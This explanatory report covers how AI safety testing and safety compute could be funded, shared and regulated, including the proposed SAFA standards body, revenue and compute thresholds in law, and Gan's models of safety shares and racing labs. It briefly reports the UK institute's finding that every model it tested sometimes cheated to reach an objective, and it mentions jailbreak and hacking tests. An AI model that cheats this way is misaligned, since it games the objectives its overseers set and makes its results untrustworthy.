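The UK and US institutes decide which models to test. They can download an open-weight model and test it without its developer's permission, but they need a company's cooperation to test a closed model before release. Small developers that publish their weights therefore get free tests without asking for them, but often too late to fix problems before release.

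Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recommends that Britain concentrate on this kind of testing. It cites the UK institute's finding that every model it tested sometimes cheated to achieve an objective, and argues that a model's origin reveals little about how to govern it. There is also an economic argument for public funding. Much of the benefit of a hacking test goes to people whom criminals might otherwise attack and who are not the developer's customers, so a small company has little commercial reason to pay for their protection.

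Public testers may also be short of resources. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders worry that the US institute lacks the money and technical expertise to examine increasingly complex models. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that the governments of countries such as India, Japan and Brazil pool their resources and share testing facilities. Together, these countries could require testing before a company sells in their markets.

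In commercial testing, by contrast, the customer chooses and pays for the test. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies products and companies, began testing chatbots and other applications built on language models. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* lists correctness, factual consistency and toxicity among the qualities BSI can measure. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's own data and filters. A bank that used one of Mistral's models could commission such a test, but the result would not show whether the model could help someone attack the bank.

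The smaller developers Mistral and Cohere signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November 2026, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised to permit some independent testing and to follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) describes a plan, announced by the French presidency, to put non-sensitive test results in a public directory. A small developer could use it to learn which faults testers had found in similar models and check for those first. But the announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

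### Grants of computing power

Outside researchers can get compute from governments and companies. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund offering grants of up to £1 million per project. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. By February 2026 OpenAI and others had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects.

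At $2 per chip-hour, £5 million would pay for over 3 million hours, enough to run about 380 H100s for a year. Cloud credits may buy less, because cloud companies often charge more than $2. At the $30 million a week estimated earlier, £5 million would pay for about a day and a half of Anthropic's safety compute, but it could still fund a lot of research on small models. The compute for Anthropic's experiment with nine automated researchers cost about $18,000, so a £1 million grant could cover more than 70 experiments of that size.

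These grants fund research and do not pay for a small developer to test its next release. Ai2, the Seattle non-profit, has received larger support for its models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for an Ai2-led project to build open models for science over five years. The total is about $30 million a year, close to what MiniMax spent on final training runs in its most recent reported year. The money is for building models, and Ai2 would have to decide how much to spend on safety.

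### The planned standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would test the most advanced models. He compared it to FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. At first, labs would voluntarily share each new model with the body 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would need to pass them before offering a model in the US, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

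Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint safety standards body when Amodei called on September 12 for companies to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

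Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the safety group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

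李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes that report in detail. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's institute.

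If SAFA only writes standards, small developers could copy them but would have to pay for their own tests. If SAFA runs tests, it could spread the cost over its members or let small developers use its equipment for free. However, SAFA does not plan to start with small developers. According to 李, the working group did not expect to include Meta or the many open-model developers in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

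SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The White House has instead been working on a separate accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the developers with less compute signed the accord, and it does little to share the cost of testing because each company hires its own auditor.

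### Gomez's objection

The day after Amodei's call, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay against the large labs' proposals. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who should write them, who should have a say in them and whom they should protect. He calls the labs a cartel that wants to dictate terms to everyone else while deciding how fast the technology advances.

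Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms whose ratings would count under its rules, but never published criteria for others to qualify. The firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. He fears that AI evaluators could end up with the same protected position and the same dependence on the companies they judge.

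Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how safety rules could protect leading AI companies. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to its work and wants governments to require the same of its competitors. The promise alone costs Anthropic money, but it becomes an advantage if the law imposes the same cost on rivals who can less easily afford it, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs.

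The large labs have mostly proposed rules for companies their own size. Hassabis would not expect start-ups or universities to submit models that are behind the frontier. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, based on a framework it published in June. The framework would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and, if its spending in the first half of the year continued, spent about $366 million on research compute. On these figures, the framework would not apply to Z.ai, so it would not directly raise the company's costs.

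Company size alone does not explain the division either. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has plenty of compute, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. But Meta trails the three labs planning SAFA, so it could be one of the rivals whose costs would rise.

The reply is less convincing for Hassabis's plan, which defines a frontier model by its benchmark results, not its developer's revenue. A small developer whose model reached that level would also have to wait 30 days and would lose sales while it waited. Customers could also put pressure on exempt companies. Biometric Update notes that buyers and insurers increasingly want independent evidence about AI products, and a bank might insist on a SAFA certificate even if no law required one.

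The exemptions leave open Gomez's question about who writes the rules. A federal agency oversees FINRA, but the current plan for SAFA includes no government oversight. The candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser reportedly included Paul Christiano, who is on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that the public and governments should find the solutions in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Anthropic's draft bill would move some way towards this by requiring outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department.

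Sharing tests is also easier to defend than agreeing to slow down. Lawyers have warned that coordination among the big labs could count as restricting output, which US competition law forbids, according to Infocom, a Greek technology publication. Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought it was unnecessary. If three companies publish a hacking test, their rivals can use it and nobody has to produce less. Gomez's charge of a cartel therefore applies much more strongly to an agreement on the pace of development than to common tests. Cohere signed up to common technical standards in the Paris call two months after his essay.

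### Size thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly dealt with unequal resources by exempting developers below a certain size. They measure size by revenue, the number of operations used to train a model, or both.

| Law or proposal | Developers covered |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue |
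| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of other models the European Commission selects |
| Anthropic's framework for a US law | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending a year |

The New York figures come from the amended act, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires these developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds. In the EU, a developer above the threshold must test its model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but it can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)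 notes that the government has not yet set thresholds.

The EU's threshold is much easier to reach. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million, and one at the American threshold of 10²⁶ costs about $220 million. MiniMax spent roughly $32 million on all its final training runs in a year, so it could have crossed the EU threshold by putting most of that money into one model. It would have needed more than its entire compute budget to cross the American one.

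A revenue threshold protects small firms from fixed costs. If audits and tests cost every company $5 million a year, they would take 1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and almost 5 percent from Z.ai. If they cost $25 million, the shares would be 5 and 24 percent. Some small companies might stop developing advanced models rather than pay, which would leave the market to the largest labs, as Gomez fears.

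### Capable models below the threshold

The same exemption can let a company release a dangerous model. Z.ai's models are only months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill, but its 2025 revenue was far below $500 million. At that revenue, it could release the weights of an even stronger model without any of the audits that Illinois requires of a large lab.

Revenue is a particularly poor measure for developers that give their models away or rely on investors' money. The $7 billion DeepSeek raised could pay for expensive training runs before the company earns much from customers. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover such a company once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

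Counting training operations comes closer to measuring what matters, but more efficient training methods make any fixed threshold less useful. Training DeepSeek's R1, which did badly in jailbreak tests, took less than half as many operations as the EU threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of skill to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in two years. The European Commission can apply the rules to a model below the threshold, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

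Hassabis's benchmark definition avoids this problem, since it would include a cheaply trained model as soon as its results were good enough. But someone would have to test small developers' models to find out which ones qualify. A first check of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", with 100 million tokens each, would cost about $10,000 at $10 per million tokens. A government could pay for such checks on every strong new model and require a full audit only of those that did well, whatever their developer's revenue. It would still have to decide who pays for the full audit of a small company's model, which could cost millions.

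Enforcement abroad would be harder. ITPro points out that the only incentive Hassabis offers foreign developers to take part is access to the US market. This incentive is strong for a company that sells its model to American customers, but much weaker for a Chinese developer that earns most of its money at home and publishes its weights for anyone to download.

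## Proposals to reserve a share of computing power for safety

Laws with size thresholds determine which developers must test their models, but not how much they spend on safety. Some researchers want developers to reserve a minimum share of their money or computing power for it, as OpenAI voluntarily did with its 20 percent pledge in 2023. A minimum share seems fair to developers of different sizes because a company with a tenth of the compute would reserve a tenth as much, though that smaller amount may not achieve the same level of safety.

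### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) makes one of the most demanding proposals. According to Gan, it calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute, while the one-third target is a share of the whole research budget, so the two cannot be compared directly. If the target applied to research compute alone, Anthropic would have to use between five and six times as much compute for safety as it did in the week it measured. MiniMax would have to spend about $47 million of its $141 million research compute budget on safety, more than the roughly $32 million it spent on final training runs.

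But a research budget also includes salaries, so a developer could meet much of the target by hiring people. That would suit small developers, since people account for most of the fixed cost of safety work. "Ethical use" is also broad enough that work on bias or privacy might count, and a Chinese developer could argue that the content security work its regulator demands counts too.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

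The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes two minimum shares of compute. The group, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, wrote the post in about a week and calls its ideas tentative. It was responding to an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research.

As an example, the group suggests that leading US companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for building stronger models. The customer minimum would slow progress but let companies keep earning money. The safety minimum would put some of the freed compute into studying and managing the risks of the companies' own systems. Some of that work needs a lot of compute, either for experiments or for better monitoring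 of models in use.

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, compute would count toward the reserved share if the company published the code and results, apart from exceptions that auditors had approved. The company could also donate the compute to outside non-profits that work on AI safety. Auditors would not have to judge whether research is really about safety. One percent of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 would have been about 12,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as MiniMax could rent with its whole compute budget.

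The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capability research. It would raise the minimum to about 25 percent once the rules seemed to be advancing safety without advancing capability too much.

Some small developers would find the customer minimum hard to meet. Z.ai used about 5 percent of its compute spending for customers in the first half of 2025. To reach 70 percent without cutting its total compute spending, it would have needed about 15 times as much customer demand. MiniMax, at 21 percent, would have needed more than three times as much. Neither would have to comply, because the proposal covers only US companies at the frontier. A similar rule elsewhere would have to allow for developers with few customers.

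The AI Futures Project also objects that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, but the time would be more useful later, when the dangers are greater and AI can help with safety research. The group would prefer that the government require each company to keep its risk, as estimated by outside assessors, below a limit such as 1 percent a month. It accepts that these estimates are subjective and that companies would press the assessors to lower them.

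Two related proposals do not reserve a fixed share of compute for safety. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests requiring companies to split their compute, for example with 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development. His example does not divide the 20 percent between safety and capability. The US think tank IFP (Institute for Progress) proposes incentives that would apply only if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. These would encourage companies to move resources to customers or to work that makes further automation safer, including work that helps society withstand the effects of AI.

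### How Gan's model works

The economist Gan compares ways to provide resources for extra safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Gan assumes this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| x | Share of compute for capability research | 50 percent |
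| s | Share for safety research | 5 percent |
| i | Share for customers | 45 percent |
| K | The lab's total compute | Starts at 1 and doubles every six months |
| F | Capability of the lab's best model | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| φ(F) | How productive research is with a model of capability F | Ten times higher at the end than at the start |
| ε | How strongly the pace of research responds to compute | 1/2 |

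As before, x + s + i = 1. Capability advances at this pace:

pace of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The product xK is the compute that capability research receives. With ε = 1/2, quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace of research. As models improve, φ(F) rises and research speeds up even if compute stays the same.

In the earlier example, the lab raises safety's share of its compute from 5 to 10 percent by taking compute from capability research. This slows research to √0.9, or about 95 percent, of its previous pace, and the takeoff period lasts about 18.6 months instead of 18. The delay is under three weeks partly because the lab's total compute keeps growing, so a slowed lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

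Safety research builds up knowledge, which Gan calls S. The speed of learning, relative to its speed at a 5 percent share, is:

speed of learning = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s ÷ 5%)

At the starting share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns by studying models already in use. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth.

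The danger in any month has two parts. One comes from using a model of a given capability, and it adds up for as long as the lab stays at that level. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan multiplies both by e^(−S), so everything the lab learns about safety reduces the danger at every later stage. A year of learning at the starting speed reduces it to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If H is the total danger over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

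In the scenario, this probability is 75 percent at full speed. By Gan's formulas, it falls to about 63 percent if the lab doubles safety's share of compute by taking five percentage points from research. If the lab takes them from the compute that serves customers instead, every new capability arrives on its original date and the probability falls to about 65 percent. Taking the compute from research lowers the probability slightly more because the lab has more time to learn before it reaches each level.

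### Whether customers or research should pay

Customers wait longer for better models in exchange for that small advantage, so Gan asks which source removes more danger per unit of service customers lose. The answer depends on what happens to the chips that capability research no longer needs once the takeoff period ends.

If all those chips can serve customers at once, finishing late causes a large loss, and the compute for extra safety work should come from compute now serving customers. If the chips cannot serve customers, perhaps because the lab built them into systems suited only to training, delay causes a smaller loss, and some of the compute should come from capability research too. In the main scenario, the answer changes when customers can use 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period.

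The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how a lab already divides its compute. Once capability research takes more than about 64 percent, the lab loses less by cutting research than by cutting service to customers, even if customers can use every freed chip. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 put at least 73 percent of compute spending into uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that such a lab should take extra safety compute from capability research, although the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use. The same reasoning applies more strongly to Z.ai, which spent about 95 percent of its compute budget on research and used almost no compute to serve customers.

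Gan compares policies that each take away 11.5 percent of the service customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. This loss allows a higher constant safety share of 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers the probability to 51 percent. Under this policy, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later stage, and customers lose less service when compute is diverted early because the models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips.

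The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on assumed risks and is not a forecast. Gan took the 75 percent from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, which also supposed that strict risk limits could cut the probability to 40 percent. Gan then set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce the same cut. If the pause cut the probability only to 50 percent, the same early spending would leave it at 58 percent. The policy lowers a starting probability of 25 percent to 14 percent, and a starting probability of 10 percent to about 5 percent. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though these surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

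### A developer with a tenth of the compute

Gan's main model describes only one lab. If the model applied literally to a developer with a tenth of the compute and the same 50, 5 and 45 percent split, that developer's capability research would run at √0.1, or 32 percent, of the leading lab's pace, so its takeoff period would last about 33 months. Its safety learning would not slow, because that depends only on the share of compute, which is the same for both. The odd result is that the small developer would reach every stage with much more safety knowledge than the large one.

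In an extension, Gan lets safety learning depend on the amount of compute, but uses this to study how a single lab's compute grows. The same idea can describe two developers. Let R be a developer's compute as a fraction of a leading lab's at the same date:

speed of learning = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(sR ÷ 5%)

For a leading lab, R is 1 and nothing changes. For a developer with a tenth of the compute, R is 0.1, and a 5 percent safety share gives 66 percent of the leading lab's learning speed, while a 25 percent share gives 85 percent. To learn as fast as a leading lab that reserves 5 percent, the small developer would have to reserve 50 percent.

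A small developer could make up for some of this by reaching each level of capability later than the leader, which gives it more months to learn about safety. A developer that relied only on its own research would be about 15 months behind by the end of the takeoff period and would have more safety knowledge than the leader had at the same capability. But small developers also catch up by copying and distilling, and most of the lags testers have measured are between three and eight months. The table shows the share of computing power a small developer would need to devote to safety to have as much safety knowledge at the end of that period as a leading lab that devotes 5 percent.

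| Months behind the leading lab | Safety share needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 26 percent |
| 6 | 12.5 percent |
| 9 | 5.6 percent |

At six months behind, a developer that spent only 5 percent would finish with less knowledge than the leader had, and its AI model would be about 21 percent more dangerous at the same capability. In this version of the theoretical model, distillation therefore lets a developer skip capability research, but the developer also loses time it would otherwise have had for safety research.

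These shares are too high if leading labs publish their safety methods, because a small developer could then use those methods instead of developing its own. They are too low if the half of learning that needs no dedicated compute depends on having many customers. The square root is also a guess, because experiments that need a strong model may be impossible below a certain budget.

If the square-root relationship is roughly right, extra compute does more good where there is little of it. Suppose a leading lab moves 1 percent of its total compute from its safety research to that of a developer a tenth its size. The lab's safety share falls from 5 to 4 percent, and it learns about 5 percent more slowly. The small developer learns about 18 percent faster. Donated compute or public funding could produce such a transfer, but a uniform minimum share would not. Gan mentions that the economist Charles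 Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Large labs would pay most of such a tax, and a government could spend the money on work that every developer could use.

### Labs that compete

A second limitation of the one-lab model is that it leaves out rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from finishing early, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

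The labs respond to a minimum safety share by racing harder. The table shows what happens when a rule imposes the same safety share on all three labs, again starting from an assumed 75 percent.

| Safety share | Capability research share the labs choose | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 67.5 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 53.6 percent |

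With 25 percent of compute for safety and 75 percent for capability research, none is left for customers. No real company would choose that, but the labs in Gan's model do because Gan left income from customers out of their goals. Still, the result shows why the AI Futures Project combines its safety minimum with a minimum for customers. With 70 percent reserved for customers and 25 percent for safety, a lab cannot take compute from customers to speed up. Capability research gets the remaining 5 percent, and the group assumes that published safety research would help it as much as another 5 percent. With the equivalent of a 10 percent share, the takeoff period would last about 28 months instead of 18 by Gan's formula.

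A rule that also sets the labs' research share lowers the probability far more than a safety minimum alone. If the labs choose one research share together, the probability falls to 6 percent even with only 5 percent of computing power devoted to safety, but they then do almost no capability research and the takeoff period lasts 69 months. If one lab alone cuts its research share to 5 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 44 percent, and the probability falls only to 65 percent. If all three labs made the same cut, it would fall to 40 percent.

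Gan's three labs have equal compute, so these results do not show what a small competitor would do. A race model by Armstrong and colleagues, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), gives some hints. In the model, each firm has a level of capability and gives up some speed for safety. A more capable firm gives up a smaller proportion of its speed to reach a given level of safety. If a precaution reduces a firm's speed by one unit, for instance, a firm with ten units loses a tenth and a firm with two loses half.

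In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants behaved much as this model would suggest. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind in a simulated race, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Unsafe development in the game was faster and gave players a chance to catch up, and the participants were not running companies, so the experiment is weak evidence about Moonshot or Mistral. It suggests that a developer could cut safety work because it is behind, even if it has enough compute.

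The number of developers may matter too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), whose work Gan describes, model firms that each divide their resources once between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. In Gan's own model, each added lab brings its own compute, and the overall danger still rises in the cases tested. Both results are evidence against spreading compute among more developers without a rule that limits the race.

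Competing firms may sometimes pause development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms and a safety threshold that rises over time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold. In one outcome, equally capable firms both pause when they are slightly above the threshold but race when they are far above it. The firms can also get stuck in a race even when the threshold rises almost as fast as their capabilities can. A small developer is rarely as capable as a leading lab, so a pause that depends on equal capability would be less likely to include it.

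### Checking how developers use their chips

A minimum share works only if someone can check it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. It lists several things verification could cover, including training runs, safety tests, the uses of a finished model, and the size and speed of computing resources. As with Anthropic's measurement, auditors can count chips and running hours but would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research.

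A company knows much more about its own research than a regulator does, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work. Even a cooperative company may not have the records an auditor would need. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by Gan, that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its estimate of the compute used for safety relied on best-effort labels.

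Gan tested fixed divisions of compute under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. When safety work did not advance capability, a division chosen in advance kept the probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice tested. When safety work also advanced capability, the difference reached 5.9 percentage points in the main scenario. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning how much safety work speeds up capability than from learning exactly how productive that work is.

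The AI Futures Project's main reply is that auditors should check whether a company publishes its research instead of judging what the research is for. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capability became public. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then fund the work alone and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat.

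One drawback of publication is that a company required to publish all its code may avoid using its best methods in safety experiments, so the results may apply poorly to its real models. The group would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details. Another drawback is that publishing advances in capability helps everyone who wants to build a stronger model, including developers the rule does not cover.

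The incentive is weaker for developers that already publish their methods. DeepSeek released GRPO, its reinforcement learning method, without being required to. If auditors checked only for publication, DeepSeek could count similar work as safety research without changing what it does. A rule for open developers would still need a definition of safety, which Dean and Larsen and others have had trouble writing.

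As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors check whether the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any advances in its own models. The regulator could then adjust the minimum to offset that gain. This would let companies keep more of their work private, but auditors would need to be able to estimate the value of unpublished research.

A customer minimum is easier to check, because auditors mainly have to confirm that requests come from outside. But a lab could still get around it by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the lab's own model and then buying the data back, or by training on customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. It prefers auditors with nearly the same access as employees, but thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

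Such a check would miss much of the use of open-weight models, since other companies run them for their own customers. If users moved to other hosts after a popular open release, the share of computing power Moonshot uses to serve customers would fall, even though more people were using its model. Auditors with employee-level access would also be a larger burden for a company of 400 people than for Anthropic.

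A broader transparency rule would avoid dividing research into categories. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo would require operators of the largest training data centres to publish what they do there, including their training methods, while work at data centres that serve customers would stay private. He proposes this as part of a verified agreement between the US and China and argues that it would speed up safety research and make the agreement easier to enforce. Small developers would get the leading labs' methods for free. The leading labs would lose much of the advantage they had paid for, so they would probably accept the rule only if their main rivals did too.

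Even perfect records of chip use would not measure the quality of safety research. A company could meet a 25 percent minimum with huge experiments that taught it very little. Another developer might fix a serious fault with 2,400 well-chosen examples, spend only a few dollars on compute for the final training, and be no closer to the minimum.
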